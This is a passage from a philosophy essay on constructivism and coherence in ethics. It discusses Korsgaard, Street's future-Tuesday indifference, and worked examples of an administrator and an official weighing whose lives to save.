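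Constructivists disagree about how to respond. Korsgaard argued in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that anyone who values anything must value their own humanity as the source of that value, and must therefore value humanity in others. If so, Caligula isn't coherent. The weak point is the step from valuing his own humanity to valuing everyone else's. He can accept that his choices matter because they are his, and still ask why that gives him a reason to care about other people's. An answer would have to show that he and his victims have equal standing, which is close to the anonymity that Omar rejected.

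Street accepts the conclusion instead. In *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she argued that a coherent Caligula would be so unlike any real person that our reactions to real cruelty are a poor guide to his reasons. Real tyrants have other attachments that conflict with their cruelty. If a coherent Caligula did exist, the rest of us would still have every reason to stop him.

Street's title refers to an example of Parfit's, a man who cares about pain in the usual way except that he is indifferent to any pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. As Chappell explains in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Street distinguishes two versions of this man. One man's preferences change at midnight, so on Tuesday he bitterly regrets his choice, and we can criticise him because his preferences conflict over time.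 The other never changes his mind, so coherence over time gives us no grounds to criticise him.

Street's reply may save constructivism, but it gives up the idea that coherent values must be acceptable to other people. It also leaves people with too few reasons in some cases. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes a diner who judges both that she ought to have the soup rather than the salad and that she ought to have the salad rather than the soup. On Street's view, this direct conflict means she has made neither judgement, so she seems to have no reason to eat either dish.

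The result is worse for a hospital administrator. If he judged that he ought to save the child, and also that he ought to save the pensioners instead, he would have no reason to save any of them. Judging that he ought to save someone wouldn't give him a reason to save the child, because Street's principle passes reasons from an end only to the means necessary for it, and he could save the pensioners instead. If the principle also covered sufficient means, the paper points out, a hungry person would have a reason to kill herself, since that would end her hunger. The more natural view is that the child and the pensioners give the administrator reasons to help them, however confused he is.

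### Finding hidden weights

More modestly, coherence can show people what their choices already imply. Robert may refuse to say what a child is worth compared with an old person, but his purchases still limit the possible answers. Carlsmith makes the general point that people who refuse to name a number still give things weight, and only avoid taking responsibility for doing so.

His main example is a gardener deciding whether to go for a walk when deer might come and eat the garden. If she stays at home, she may think the deer are likely to come, or she may think they are unlikely to come but value the garden far more than a walk. We can't tell which from this one decision, but we can find out by asking further questions.

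The method would settle many arguments in hospitals. Suppose Robert refuses to fund an operation that might save a child, because the same money will certainly save two old people. He could believe that saving a child is worth saving five old people and that the operation has less than a 40% chance of success, or that a child is worth 20 and the chance is below 10%. A surgeon who wants to change his mind needs to know which. She can ask whether he would rather win a prize if the operation succeeds or win the same prize if he draws a red ball from an urn in which 30% of the balls are red. If he chooses the operation, he thinks its chance of success is above 30%, so his refusal implies that he values a child at fewer than seven old people. She can then argue with him about how much a child's life is worth rather than about the operation's chance of success.

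An administrator who sees such a number for the first time may well reject it. Robert might learn that he has been treating one child as equal to one and a half old people and find that he can't defend this to anyone, including himself. Calculating the weight lets him recognise that it is wrong, which he couldn't do while it was hidden in a budget, but the arithmetic doesn't itself show that it is wrong.

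### Whether incoherent people have reason to change

Coherence arguments assume that people who discover a conflict in their preferences have reason to remove it. Grace isn't sure that they always do, by their own standards. For example, the Robert with three exchange rates went from saving six 70-year-olds to saving four, and each step was acceptable by those rates. Why should he act on his objection to the overall result rather than his approval of each step?

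He should, because the complaint depends on less than his exchange rates do. He doesn't need any exchange rate between age groups to see that saving six 70-year-olds is better than saving four. He would still believe this whichever of his three rates he gave up, though he may well be unsure about all three. Someone without such a firm belief is in a different position. For example, if the person trading pizza slices doesn't care about the penny or the time, they have lost nothing they value.

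So Robert has a reason to change something. He could count a child as six 70-year-olds instead of four, or as two 50-year-olds instead of three, or he could count a 50-year-old as one and a third 70-year-olds instead of two. Any one of these changes would remove the conflict, but which patients live depends on which he makes. He could also keep his rates and adopt a rule against ending up with fewer survivors in one group and no more in any other. That would prevent the loss, but he would sometimes have to refuse a swap that his rates favour.

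A person's values can also get worse as they become more coherent. Suppose an official has two funds. The first can save two compatriots or fifteen foreigners, and the second can save three compatriots or twelve foreigners. He counts one compatriot as much as ten foreigners when allocating the first fund, but an appeal to his conscience leads him to count everyone equally when allocating the second.

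| Official's weights | Compatriots saved | Foreigners saved |
|---|---|---|
| Ten to one, then equal | 2 | 12 |
| Always ten to one | 5 | 0 |
| Always equal | 0 | 27 |

His shifting weights produce a dominated choice, because he could have saved three compatriots and fifteen foreigners by reversing both decisions. If he notices this and settles on weighting compatriots ten to one over foreigners, coherence arguments will no longer count against him, but nine fewer people will survive than when he was inconsistent. If he settles on equal weights, thirteen more people will survive than when he was inconsistent. To choose between these weightings, he needs a view about what foreigners are owed.
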